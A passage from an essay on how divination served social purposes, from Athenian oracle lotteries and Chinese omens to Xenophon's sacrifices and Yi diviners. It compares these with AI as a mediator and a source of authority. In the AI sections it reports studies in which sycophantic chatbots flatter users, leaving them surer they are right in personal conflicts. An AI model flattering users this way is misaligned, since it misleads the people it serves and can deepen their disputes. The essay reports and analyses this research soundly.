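3. He drew out the sheets one at a time, put the first in a gold jug and the second in a silver one, and closed them. A third official added the public seal, and any Athenian who wished could add his own.
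4. Treasurers took the jugs to the Acropolis, while three envoys went to Delphi and asked whether to follow the sheet in the gold jug or the one in the silver jug.
5. When they returned, the assembly heard the answer and officials opened the jugs and read out the sheets.

The result was to leave the land untilled. Bowden observes that, from outside, this was an elaborate and expensive way to toss a coin. The Athenians believed that Apollo could read the tin through the metal around it.

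The procedure protected Athens against a biased oracle. A Phocian army had occupied Delphi since 356, so the sanctuary was hardly neutral. But a bribed priestess would not have known which jug to choose. Even if she had answered "gold" to every question of this kind, shaking the bronze jug would have given each option an equal chance. The Athenians had in effect moved the randomness from Delphi to their own assembly, where thousands of citizens could watch it.

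The procedure did not protect anyone against whoever drafted the two options, which were to lease the land or leave it alone. Sharing the rent with Megara was not on either sheet. The Megarians had no part in the procedure, and the decree bound only Athenians. If it coordinated anyone, it was the citizens of Athens, some of whom may have wanted the rent while others feared offending the goddesses. The answer also removed one cause of friction with Megara, but only by luck. If the other sheet had been in the chosen jug, Athens would have farmed the disputed land with a god's approval, which might have made the quarrel worse.

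Historians disagree about how typical this consultation was. Bowden sees no good reason to doubt that it was normal Athenian practice in the fourth century. In a lecture described in Doran's *Faith and Fortune* (2018), the classicist Lisa Maurizio argues that the priestess did not draw lots at all. In her chapter *A Reconsideration of the Pythia’s Use of Lots*, she also questions the assumption that chance devices would have limited the oracle to confirming or denying what a client asked. If other consultations were open conversations, the priestess could have used what she knew, and rivals would have had more reason to worry about whom she favoured.

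### Announcing what most people already think

The Ndembu diviners Victor Turner studied brought people together, usually by announcing what most of those present already thought. They learned this by reading their clients' reactions, though some clients tried to mislead them as a test.

Such a verdict can be useful even to people who already agree. Eight of twelve relatives may each suspect the same man but be afraid to say so first. Once the diviner names him, each knows the others have heard it too, and they can act together.

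A diviner who announces the majority view differs most clearly from a random oracle in how he treats the minority. Suppose the same twelve relatives split eight to four in ten separate disputes. A random oracle would side with the four in about five of them, and the diviner in none. He would disappoint fewer people each time, but always the same ones. In the example of the two neighbours, a man was better off without the oracle if he won less than 30% of the time. A faction that always loses has the same reason to stop consulting him, and may leave the village instead. Rivals most need help when the two camps are equal in size, but then this diviner has no majority view to announce.

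### AI as a mediator

An AI system can learn the views of a group far more directly than a diviner can. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Its language model is now long out of date, but its design is still instructive.

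Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a public question. An AI system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. The members then criticized the chosen statement in writing, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Views within the groups also moved closer together.

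The system is much closer to Turner's diviner than to the poison oracle, because it predicted what people would accept and put it into words. It seems to have treated minorities better than the diviner did, since the successful statements included dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority view. But the statements weren't binding, and a person could endorse a balanced paragraph about immigration without giving up anything material, such as a field.

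Later work applied similar methods to people in a real conflict. In *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe a process held from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Over several rounds, language models helped turn contributions from more than 100 Israelis and Palestinians into joint statements. At least 84% of the participants on each side endorsed the final set, which included demands to world leaders. Counting each side separately is sensible because it prevents a large side from outvoting a small one. But the participants already worked for peace, and the governments and armed groups fighting the war took no part.

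AI systems also seem to be good at a mediator's ordinary work. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues gave 50 written disputes to language models and to people. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the models' messages to the parties as equal to or better than the human ones in 84% of cases. However, the disputes were invented, so the study didn't test whether the messages would calm real people in a dispute.

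In all these tests, the parties shared one mediator. Rivals who each consult a chatbot in private may end up further apart, because language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the person who asks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

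The neighbours' game shows how costly this could be. Suppose each man asks his own chatbot, which tells him to stand firm 70% of the time, and both men follow the advice. They will clash 49% of the time and average −0.45 each, which is worse than the 1.2 they could expect with no advice at all. If they put one neutrally worded question to one model together, they would at least hear the same answer. (Two separate questions might also get matching answers, given how alike the answers of AI models often are, but only if neither man slanted his account.)

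### When rivals doubt the model

A shared answer helps only if both sides accept it, and each side will judge the model by the bias it suspects. Two governments with payoffs like the neighbours' might consider letting a model decide a series of small border disputes. If the model is even-handed but one government thinks it will favour the other 80% of the time, that government expects to win only 20% of the disputes, less than the 30% it needs, so it will refuse. Tests that prove the model is fair will not change this unless the government trusts the testers.

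Suspicion of this kind is already common. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On more than half the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw most models' answers as leaning left. Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted.

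A model's influence is also easy to weaken. DiGiuseppe and Robison report in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) that ChatGPT changed people's minds about economic misconceptions 28% less when a short message warned them that it was biased against their party. Persuading one person is different from mediating between two, but a politician who expected to lose a mediation could easily issue such a warning. The warning would be more believable if the model came from a company in the rival's country, because the company can change how the model answers.

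Rivals can reduce the problem by hiding their identities from the model. They could write one description of the dispute together, call themselves Party 1 and Party 2, and ask the model once in front of witnesses. This would work for a debt dispute between two unknown firms, but not for a dispute over a famous border, which a model would recognize from the facts.

Governments that distrusted every model could follow the Athenians' example by agreeing on two settlements that both could accept, sealing them in envelopes marked A and B, and having a model pick a letter. Without information about what was in the envelopes, the model could not favour either government. It might well pick A more often than B, so somebody would have to shuffle the settlements before sealing them. The shuffle would already make the choice random, so the governments could open the first envelope without using a model.

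## Giving authority to a decision already made

A ruler can often force a decision through, but may still consult an oracle after making it, hoping that soldiers and taxpayers will go along more willingly if a god approves. Scholars call this legitimation. Two equal rivals have a different reason to accept an oracle's settlement, because neither can force one on the other.

Divine approval of a ruler is broader than divine approval of a decision. If Heaven favours an emperor, his subjects have a reason to obey all his orders, and any impressive event can serve as evidence of that favour, even if nobody asked for a sign. But somebody usually has to ask for approval of a particular war, and the answer may be no.

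### Signs in favour of a ruler

The kings of the Shang dynasty, who ruled part of northern China until about 1050 BCE, had diviners heat turtle shells and cattle shoulder blades and read the cracks. The diviners carved hollows into the back of the shell to control the shape of the cracks, and engravers often recorded the question on the shell afterwards. The king himself often announced what the cracks meant.

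*Divination and Power* (Flad 2008) compares oracle bones from several regions of early China and treats divination as a source of social and political power. In Hong's summary, Flad argues that the elaborate procedures of the Shang and the Zhou, the dynasty that followed, supported the institutions of the state. They could have done this by making nobles depend on the king. If only the king's specialists could perform the ritual properly, a noble who wanted to know what the royal ancestors thought would have to go through him, which would give him authority whether the ancestors answered yes or no.

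But a rich court has elaborate versions of most things, so the bones may be more a result of royal power than a cause of it. Archaeologists could compare regions to see whether elaborate divination appeared before or after strong rulers, though the bones would still be poor evidence of what farmers thought of the king.

Some people accused the Yongzheng Emperor, who ruled China from 1723 to 1735, of stealing the throne. His father, the Kangxi Emperor, had kept his choice of heir secret until he died. When the normally muddy Yellow River ran unusually clear, Yongzheng announced that his late father was showing his approval from the other world. The accusation was about what Kangxi had wanted, so it made sense to claim Kangxi's approval rather than just say that Heaven was pleased with the empire.

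Elvin writes in *Who was Responsible for the Weather?* that what the Yongzheng emperor really thought of the sign is a mystery. In a passage quoted by Hong, Elvin reasons that Yongzheng must have expected to persuade many people, since an emperor who makes such a claim to sceptics risks mockery.

An earlier emperor, Yongle, had used a sign in much the same way. *Ortai, the Yongzheng Emperor, and the Multicolored World of China's Southwestern Frontier* (Bellemare, 2022) recounts rumours that he was the son of a concubine, not the empress. In 1407, coloured clouds and other wonders appeared over Nanjing while a visiting Tibetan lama performed a mass for the couple Yongle claimed as his parents. A painted scroll recorded the wonders at length.

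The Yongzheng emperor also received a report of multicoloured clouds. His governor-general in the southwest, Ortai, said they had shone over Kunming in November 1728, just after officials there had celebrated the emperor's fiftieth birthday. (Ice crystals in clouds near the sun can produce such colours, and Yunnan's mountains make them fairly likely there.) The timing was convenient because critics were attacking Ortai's violent campaigns against the region's native chiefs, and a minor scholar, Zeng Jing, had written a letter questioning the emperor's legitimacy and calling for rebellion. The emperor had the report published with an edict that credited the clouds to the loyalty of Ortai and his subordinates. The clouds therefore supported both the ruler and a disputed policy, although nobody had asked Heaven about the policy.

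Officials in the southwest received promotions and rewards after this report. Over the reign, officials across the empire reported 28 sightings of auspicious clouds, and Bellemare thinks the rewards may explain the number. Ortai had based his case on rarity, having found only a handful of sightings in Yunnan before the dynasty and no record anywhere of clouds that lasted for hours on an emperor's birthday. That argument must have been much weaker by the twenty-eighth report.

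In Chinese political thought, Heaven sent both good and bad signs without being asked. Dong Zhongshu, a Han dynasty scholar, taught that Heaven first sends disasters to warn a state that is losing its way, and then strange omens if nobody reforms. An emperor could publicize the good signs and ignore the rest, but once he had cited a clear river as a sign of Heaven's approval, he would have found it harder to deny that the next flood was a warning.

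A dream was safer, because only the dreamer could check it. According to the official history of the Eastern Han, its founder told a general before taking the throne that he had dreamed of riding a red dragon into the sky and had woken with his heart pounding. The general took this as a sign of the Mandate of Heaven and began discussing with his colleagues how to make him emperor. The dream is very weak evidence that Heaven had chosen him, since anyone who wanted the throne could report one, and later historians had a motive to invent one. It may have worked better as a hint that let the generals know he was willing and allowed them to propose making him emperor as Heaven's idea.

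### Xenophon's question to Delphi

Asking about a particular decision is riskier, but an asker can word the question to remove the risk. Xenophon describes doing this in *Anabasis*. In about 401 BCE, his friend Proxenus invited him to join Cyrus, a Persian prince who was gathering an army. Xenophon discussed the offer with Socrates, who worried that Athens might hold a friendship with Cyrus against Xenophon, because Cyrus was thought to have helped Sparta in its war with Athens. Socrates advised him to consult the god at Delphi about the journey.

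Xenophon went to Delphi, but he asked Apollo which gods he should sacrifice to in order to complete his planned journey and come home safely. Apollo told him. Socrates criticized him for deciding by himself to go and asking only how best to go, but said that since he had put the question that way, he must do everything the god had directed. Xenophon made the sacrifices and sailed.

Whichever gods Delphi named, its answer could not have kept him at home. But he could truthfully say afterwards that he had consulted the oracle about the expedition and followed its instructions, which might have been useful since his city was likely to disapprove.

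Dorion observes in *The Reception and Interpretation of Xenophon's Discussion with Socrates in the Anabasis* that Xenophon seems, at first glance, to want to get around both Socrates and the oracle. Xenophon may also have been sincere. A man who has firmly decided to travel can still want the right gods on his side, and if that was his aim, he got the information he came for. His reporting of Socrates' rebuke also counts slightly in his favour.

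Socrates saw the problem with Xenophon's question as soon as he heard how it was worded. Such a question gives authority to a decision only among people who don't know exactly what was asked.

### Ways to get a favourable answer

Someone who wants approval can also choose the diviner, repeat the rite, or publish only the good results. People who relied on divination knew this could happen, and some of their customs protected against it, intentionally or not.

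| What the asker does | Example | A protection |
|---|---|---|
| Words the question so that no answer forbids the plan | Xenophon asks which gods to sacrifice to | Officials write out both options in public, as the Athenians did with their tin sheets |
| Chooses a friendly diviner | Mesopotamian kings employ diviners who read omens in their favour | Clients go to a stranger, as the Gisu of Uganda do |
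| Repeats the rite until the answer is good | A general sacrifices again after a bad result | Custom requires several good results in a row, as in Taiwan |
| Publishes only the good results | Yongzheng publishes reports of auspicious clouds | The asker performs the rite before witnesses |

The Gisu prefer distant diviners because a local one may have heard about the case through gossip. A distant diviner is also less likely to have a stake in the answer. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer uses the term "ostensive detachment" for a visible demonstration that the diviner did not author the answer. A diviner on a king's payroll would find this harder to demonstrate than a stranger who knows nothing of the quarrel, though a procedure that visibly depends on chance can help him.

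Leaders sometimes had to provide such a demonstration themselves. Later in the same expedition, after Cyrus had died, the Greeks were trying to get home and were camped on the coast with no ships and little food. The sacrifices for their departure came out badly. Xenophon writes that some people accused him of getting the soothsayer to say so, because he wanted to found a city there. He announced that anyone could attend the next day's sacrifice, and he invited every soothsayer in the army to help inspect the animals. The omens stayed bad, and he refused to march. His soldiers evidently thought that a general could corrupt an omen, at least when he stood to gain from it.

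Selective publication can improve an oracle's reputation, which makes its approval more valuable to a ruler. Hong and a colleague collected predictions of babies' sex from Chinese historical texts and found that about 90% were right, although chance would give about 50%. Writers could have produced this record from chance guesses by writing down every success and one of every nine failures.

### The arithmetic of repetition

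Suppose a sacrifice comes out favourably 30% of the time, whatever the general is planning. If he stops at the first good sign, he fails to get approval only if every attempt goes badly. His chance of approval within *n* attempts is therefore

1 − 0.7ⁿ,

which is 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten.

A rule that requires consistent results has the opposite effect. In Taiwan, people who throw divination blocks called poe typically treat an answer as confirmed only after three positive results in a row. Hong compares a throw to a coin toss, so the chance of confirmation is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

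This works only if something also limits the number of attempts. Someone free to start again after each failure would need 14 throws on average to get three positive throws in a row. At least one of ten separate attempts at three in a row would succeed 74% of the time. In one passage, Xenophon sacrifices as many as three times on a single question and then waits until the next day. A daily limit like that slows a general down, which matters when his army is running out of food, but it doesn't stop him from asking again.

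Why a client asks again matters as well as how often. A client who asks for a second result after a good first one is checking the answer, as the Azande did with their second fowl, but one who asks again only after a bad result is looking for permission.

### Why an oracle must be able to refuse

A ruler's audience can adjust for repetition too. Suppose his nobles at first think the gods are equally likely to favour or oppose a planned war. They believe that a sacrifice comes out well 50% of the time if the gods favour the war and 10% if they oppose it. That averages 30%, which matches the share of good results the nobles have seen, although the signs are pure chance.

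If the ruler sacrifices once and the sign is good, the nobles should now think the gods favour the war with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%.

If they know he would have tried up to three times, a good sign impresses them less. They would expect one within three tries 87.5% of the time if the gods favoured the war (1 − 0.5³), but also 27.1% of the time if the gods opposed it (1 − 0.9³). Their confidence rises only to 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.271), or 76%.

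| Sacrifices the nobles know he may make | Actual chance of approval | Nobles' confidence after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 83% |
| 3 | 66% | 76% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

If the nobles will fight only when they are at least 75% confident, the ruler should allow himself up to three sacrifices. He will then have their support for 66% of his wars, compared with 30% if he sacrificed only once. With a fourth, he would get approval more often, but the nobles would not fight because approval would leave them less than 75% confident. If he could sacrifice as many times as he liked, approval would not change their confidence at all.

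In this model, the ruler does best with an oracle that he can influence a little but that still refuses him a third of the time. He has to accept some refusals because an approval persuades the nobles only to the extent that they think the gods might have withheld it. By this measure, Apollo's answer could not be evidence about whether Xenophon should go, since Xenophon's question gave the god no way to object.

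Repeating the sacrifice in secret would serve the ruler even better, until the nobles grew suspicious. If he made ten sacrifices in private and the nobles thought he had made one, he would get approval for 97% of his wars, and they would be 83% confident each time. But a ruler who really sacrificed once before each war would get five approvals in a row only about once in 400 times, so nobles who had seen five in a row would have good reason to doubt that he was sacrificing only once.

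Real audiences may be slower to catch on than these nobles. Hong argues that other people's success stories can raise someone's confidence in a method above what their own experience supports, and most people hear about far more oracle consultations than they witness. A ceremony whose outcome is already decided can also impress people with the performer's wealth and piety. But this supports the ruler in general, as the Shang kings' bones may have done, and gives opponents of a particular war little reason to change their minds.

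### Does an AI's backing make a decision more acceptable?

A leader can do all four things in the table with a chatbot. He could make ten attempts in a few minutes, without needing an animal for each, and show the public a screenshot of just one. Because chatbots can be sycophantic, he may get a yes on the first attempt. If the public understood this, it would give a chatbot's endorsement about as much weight as the nobles gave the tenth sacrifice.

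In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount a message because an AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

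This result is discouraging for a leader looking for authority. The AI label did not put people off, but it added nothing either, so the leader could have used the same argument without mentioning the AI. However, the participants were reading about policies in general, and they might have been more suspicious of a government that cited an AI to defend something it had already done.

The source of advice may matter more when people distrust human advisers. In a laboratory experiment on repeated advice, participants who could not be sure whether an adviser was biased often disregarded the advice, even when theory predicted they would follow it. They followed it substantially more when the adviser was an algorithm. This resembles ostensive detachment, because an algorithm has no reputation to protect. The effect would help a government whose experts the public suspects of having an agenda,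 provided the public doesn't suspect the model of having one too.

The authority people grant an AI also depends on its role. In a German experiment published by Starke and Lünich in 2020 and described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants saw AI decision-makers as less legitimate than human ones overall. They objected less when AI supported human decisions, but consistently regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment predates the widespread use of chatbots, but more recent surveys have found similar results. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make decisions and AI that decides in their place. People in both countries were more accepting of AI that helps.

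Appearing bound by an oracle's answer helped rulers borrow its authority. It is awkward for leaders to use AI the same way, because they apparently have to be seen to remain in charge to keep the public's consent.

People may feel this loss of control even when AI works well. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a British survey experiment in which some respondents read about the benefits of AI in routine government tasks and others read about people doing the work. The first group trusted the government more but felt they had less control, and this loss appeared in every area of government the researchers tested. General dislike of AI doesn't seem to explain the loss, because 45.4% of the second group wanted the government to give AI more tasks. Announcing that AI had recommended a new tax might therefore make people think the government more competent but feel less able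 to object.

The people hardest to persuade to accept a decision are those who wanted a different one. Political scientists call their acceptance "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a way of getting it. An AI interviewer asked people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, had more trust, and felt they better understood the other side.

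The AI in this experiment collected testimony and made no recommendations. Participants were responding at least partly to other people's experiences. A government could copy this without asking anyone to respect an AI's judgment. But the sample was small, and it is easier to be gracious about a decision in an experiment than about one that closes the local hospital.

Exposure to AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people grant it more authority. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, working for an algorithm had made little difference to their views on AI in government decisions, while factual information about AI had shifted those views significantly. A leader who wants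 voters to accept AI's authority would probably do better to explain what a model can do than to wait for them to use one at work, though an honest explanation would include how easily its answers change with the wording of the question.

None of these experiments had a leader announce an unpopular decision and cite an AI's recommendation to defend it. The closest is the experiment with the judge who released a repeat drunk driver, where following an algorithm's advice did not reduce the blame.

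### Officials who follow the advice that suits them

Officials can use a recommendation the way a ruler uses an omen, taking it as permission when it agrees with them and overlooking it when it doesn't. In *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) use the term "selective adherence" for cases where people follow advice more readily because it matches a stereotype they hold. They contrast it with automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine despite warning signs from other sources.

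In experiments in the Netherlands, participants chose which of several teachers should lose a contract. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that conflicted with it. Participants followed the prediction 12.3% of the time when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, and 8.6% of the time when it did not. This difference was no larger for the algorithm than for the human expert. This suggests that people follow advice selectively whether it comes from a person or an algorithm, and that replacing a ministry's experts with a model would do little to change that.

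Those participants were ordinary citizens. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, selective adherence did not appear. They suggest that the timing may explain this. A scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in wrongly accusing families of childcare benefit fraud, and the news coverage may have put officials on guard against discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also be better than citizens at avoiding selective adherence, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right. The evidence that officials follow algorithms selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that the public does.

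An official can mislead the public, even without prejudice about groups, by mentioning an algorithm only when it supports his decision. Suppose its recommendations match a minister's preference in 60 cases out of 100. If he cites it in those 60 and doesn't mention it in the other 40, the public will see 60 decisions that follow the algorithm's advice and none that go against it, as if it had always matched his preference. A rule that made him publish every recommendation before announcing his decision would reveal the 40 disagreements, much as Xenophon gave up the chance to hide a bad omen by letting the whole army watch the sacrifice.

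## Why these effects depend on belief in the answers

The soldiers who crowded round Xenophon's sacrifice wanted to know whether it was safe to march. Their motive is the basis of the main objection to explaining divination by its other effects. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people mostly went to diviners as they go to doctors, to get accurate information they could act on. Divination didn't provide it, so an explanation has to show how whole societies could go on thinking that it did.

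Hong and Henrich accept that divination also settled disputes, calmed people and strengthened rulers, and Henrich defends Moore's theory about the hunters. But both doubt that people divined because of these effects, and they argue that many of them would have disappeared if nobody had believed the answers.

### Clients who checked

People who used divination tried to make sure its answers were accurate. The Tiv of Nigeria were satisfied only when at least four signs from a divining chain agreed. The Quiché Maya repeated a procedure four times to find the cause of an illness. Among the Mambila, who divine with spiders, Hong reports that a diviner may first ask the spider something obvious, such as "Am I here?", and discard a spider that gets it wrong.

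The Yi of southwest China check one method of divination against another. A diviner drops an egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to learn which animal a sick person's family should sacrifice. A doubtful client can go to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to learn whether that animal will satisfy the spirit. A chicken or piglet costs roughly 20 to 60 dollars and a sheep or goat as much as 500, so the family has good reason to want the right answer.

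When Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 Yi and Wa villagers, 96% said that some diviners were better than others. Clients elsewhere look for diviners who can't already know the answer. The Chagga of Kilimanjaro and the Gisu of Uganda prefer a diviner from another village, and the Gisu may also test him. In a case that Hong quotes from the anthropologist Suzette Heald, a Gisu diviner suggested several causes for a schoolboy's illness and then several women who might have bewitched him. The boy rejected them all. He later admitted that he suspected witchcraft and that one of the women was a possibility, but he had wanted the diviner to tell him. If he had only wanted support for his suspicion, he could have agreed when the diviner named her.

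Some of this checking may have been showmanship. A Nupe diviner in Nigeria explained that he threw his shells several times because nobody believes something important after hearing it only once. The ethnographer S. F. Nadel suspected that the diviner might just be waiting for a pattern he could read more easily. Hong replies that the diviner evidently expected this explanation to convince his clients, and it would convince them only if they cared whether the answer was true.

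The evidence also suggests that comfort was not people's main reason for consulting diviners. Hong and Henrich, in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, describe fieldwork among the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi. Many of their Nuosu friends were reluctant to see a diviner because they feared a bad diagnosis. Some market diviners announced, unprompted, the age at which a client would die, and clients often told diviners to hide nothing.

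### Armies that sacrificed again

In 2013, Lisa Raphals, who compared divination in ancient China and Greece, made a similar point about war. Armies in both places kept divining after they got the answer they wanted, when generals who divined mainly to build agreement or morale would have had good reason to stop. If a sacrifice came out well 70% of the time, a general who already had a good omen would run a 30% risk of spoiling it by sacrificing again in front of his troops. That would make little sense if he only wanted to encourage them.

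The argument would be stronger if the generals had always repeated the same question. In the passage that Hong quotes, Raphals says that Chinese armies divined again to choose personnel and auspicious times and to learn their immediate prospects, so some repeat divinations were about new matters. Custom may also have required a sacrifice at each stage of a campaign. Still, a new question could also produce a discouraging answer, so a general concerned only with morale would have wanted to ask as few questions as possible.

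The events at Calpe, on the Black Sea coast, show the harm a bad answer could do. Xenophon had invited witnesses to his sacrifice there. When the omens for departure were bad for a second day, a soldier who had heard that a Spartan governor was coming with ships suggested that the gods might want them to wait. The army agreed to stay, and Xenophon asked the gods only whether he could lead the men out to find food. The omens were bad in three more sacrifices. By the next day the sheep had run out, so the Greeks bought a bullock that was pulling a wagon and sacrificed that, but the omens were still bad.

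Neon, another general, then led about 2,000 volunteers out to forage without the gods' approval. Enemy cavalry caught them scattered among the villages and killed 500. Xenophon sacrificed another bullock and marched to the rescue, though he doesn't say what the omens were. A ship later brought barley meal, wine and fresh animals. The next sacrifice succeeded at the first attempt, the soothsayer saw an eagle in a lucky position, and the army set out. Xenophon writes that when the army met the enemy that afternoon, the soothsayer immediately sacrificed again.

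This does not look like a performance for the troops, because the generals let hungry men get angry rather than announce a good omen, and the soldier who mentioned the governor's ships treated the bad omens as news about something he couldn't see. The second sacrifice, with the enemy in view, fits Raphals's pattern, since the army had already set out with good omens.

But at least seven sacrifices had failed before Neon left. If good and bad signs had been equally likely, seven failures in a row would have happened less than 1% of the time, so the rules for a good sign may have been strict, or someone's judgment may have affected the readings. The bad omens also helped by keeping most of a weakened army in camp until supplies came. Xenophon wrote the story himself, and the fate of Neon's men makes his caution look wise. Belief also had limits, since 2,000 men were hungry enough to ignore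 the omens.

### Holbraad's objection

Many anthropologists reject the idea that diviners try to provide accurate information. Martin Holbraad, who studied the Ifá oracles of Havana, wrote in a comment that Hong quotes that if divination is a technique for learning about the world, it is "an astonishingly bad one". In his view, a charitable interpretation shouldn't make diviners look like people doing bad science.

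His alternative begins with Ifá practitioners' claim that nobody can doubt the truths their oracles give. Holbraad's *Truth beyond doubt* argues that this claim would be absurd if those truths were ordinary statements about how things are, because any such statement might be false. He proposes that truth in Ifá is an event in which several "paths" of meaning meet. On this view, an oracle changes how a client's situation appears to her, and asking how often it is right misses the point.

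Holbraad was responding to William Matthews, who argues in the article *Reduction, generation, and truth* that anthropologists should take seriously diviners' claims to know things about the world. Matthews points out that Ifá leaves much to intuition, while diviners using a Chinese method called six lines prediction reach their verdicts by fixed rules. A theory of truth based on Ifá may therefore fit other kinds of divination badly. Bråten (2016) questions Holbraad's interpretation even for Cuba, and recommends studying how truth relates to doubt.

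In response to the "astonishingly bad" remark, Hong argues that people everywhere have some customs that work poorly, often because they inherited them. A method's failure doesn't show that its users wanted it for something else. This seems right, and the Gisu schoolboy plainly thought his diviner could be wrong. Holbraad may still be correct about what practitioners in Havana mean by truth. But the two theories have much the same consequence for a ruler, because an oracle that gives no information can influence people only if they accept its answers.

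### Which effects need believers

Hong argues that the social and political effects of divination depend on people having some faith in its answers. A general can use a good omen to rally soldiers who think the gods send messages through a sheep's liver, but soldiers in a modern secular army would think he had gone mad. Hong and Henrich give a legal example from late imperial China. Disrupting "earth veins" was illegal, and farmers may have opposed foreign railways by arguing that the tracks would do this. The argument was worth making only because so many people accepted that earth veins existed.

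These effects depend most on belief when a ruler wants authority. In the earlier example, nobles who thought the omens were pure chance would have stayed 50% confident in the war, however impressive the ceremony. Likewise, the Han chancellor's enemies could ruin him with a report about Mars only at a court that feared the planet.

Shifting blame doesn't always require belief in the answers. Players in the Zurich experiment punished a decider less when a die had determined the unfair split, though they all knew it was only a die. They had to believe that he didn't control the result, but not that it was wise. Belief in an oracle would probably protect a decider more.

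Rivals can also settle a contest by a coin toss that neither thinks is divinely inspired. Leeson's two neighbours need only expect each other to obey the oracle. Hunters who want to be unpredictable need no audience, as long as they follow the bone. Hong's claim is therefore right about authority, but too strong if it covers all four effects.

In theory, an omen could rally an army even if all the soldiers secretly doubted it. A soldier who thinks his comrades will stand firm only after a good sign has a reason to welcome one, whatever he believes himself. Hong mentions this possibility but thinks it was highly unlikely, given how common belief in spirits was. The effect could also collapse once a few men admitted their doubts and found that others shared them.

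### Ostensive detachment as a source of trust

In *Why divination?*, Boyer (2020) attributes people's trust in the answers to ostensive detachment, the sign that the answers are not the diviner's own. In a small village, almost anyone who claims to know who bewitched a sick man has an interest in the verdict. If the man's brother accuses a neighbour, people will remember that the brother wants the neighbour's land. They have no similar reason to discount a pattern of pebbles. Boyer argues that this detachment is enough to give divination an advantage over other sources, and that the advantage is greatest when the answer will help some people and hurt others.

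Mercier and Boyer's *Truth-making institutions* extends the explanation to oaths and ordeals. The explanation rests partly on "epistemic vigilance", the mental processes that people use to evaluate what others tell them. These processes can protect people from a liar but still fail to protect them from a source that has no information. Suppose two suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and one is the brother's enemy. The brother knows who did it. He tells the truth 60% of the time and otherwise accuses his enemy, who is guilty in half of those cases. He will be right in 80% of cases, while picking a suspect with pebbles will be right in 50%. A village that uses the pebbles to avoid his bias will be wrong more often because it gives up what he knows.

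A Nuosu ritual that Hong and Henrich watched has the same weakness. The Nuosu believe that burnt remains of dead relatives can return to a house, hide underground and make people ill. The diviner finds the place by throwing a knife or a bowl towards it, or by pointing with a long pole. Many diviners said they keep their distance so that nobody can accuse them of planting a bone. They also stay away while the family and neighbours dig and sift the soil.

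The diggers usually find something, most often charcoal. But many of these floors have charcoal under them because people used to cook over open fires there. The precautions make it hard for the diviner to cheat, but they can't show whether he would have been just as successful throwing the knife somewhere else.

### How belief survives failure

Detachment may explain why people trust an oracle at first, but they also see it fail. The Azande could blame a wrong verdict on old poison, a broken taboo, an angry ghost or sorcery. In many societies clients blame the individual diviner and look for a better one, which shows that they still trust the method.

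Diviners also earn trust by describing things that clients can check. Hong and Henrich recorded 23 sessions of Nuosu egg divination. In 17 of them the diviner named the patient's symptoms, usually about two, and clients confirmed 46% of these guesses. In ten sessions held for money, the diviners also described clients' families and homes, and were right about 55% of the time. Many of the guesses would fit almost anyone. "Who doesn't have red clothes!" one sceptical young man complained. If a client denied that a relative's child had died young, a diviner might count a pregnancy that had ended early as such a death. Most clients cannot check the diagnosis, which names the dead relative who is causing the illness, so they have to judge it by how often the diviner is right about the things they can check.

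Conversation then improves the record further. Suppose a method predicts a baby's sex correctly in 50 of 100 births. If people report all 50 successes but only a third of the failures, listeners will hear of 50 successes and about 17 failures:

50 / (50 + 17) ≈ 75%.

A family's own experience won't easily correct this figure. A family would need about 30 recorded births to tell a method that is right 75% of the time from a coin toss, and most families see fewer than that. They would also need to know that a guess will be right half the time. Hong found that many Nuosu with little schooling considered a diviner who got the baby's sex right half the time mediocre to good.

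When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the most common answer was about three quarters of the time. The average answer was 64%, and 9% of the adults said never. The match with the calculation is partly luck, because the question also covered healing rituals, and many illnesses go away on their own.

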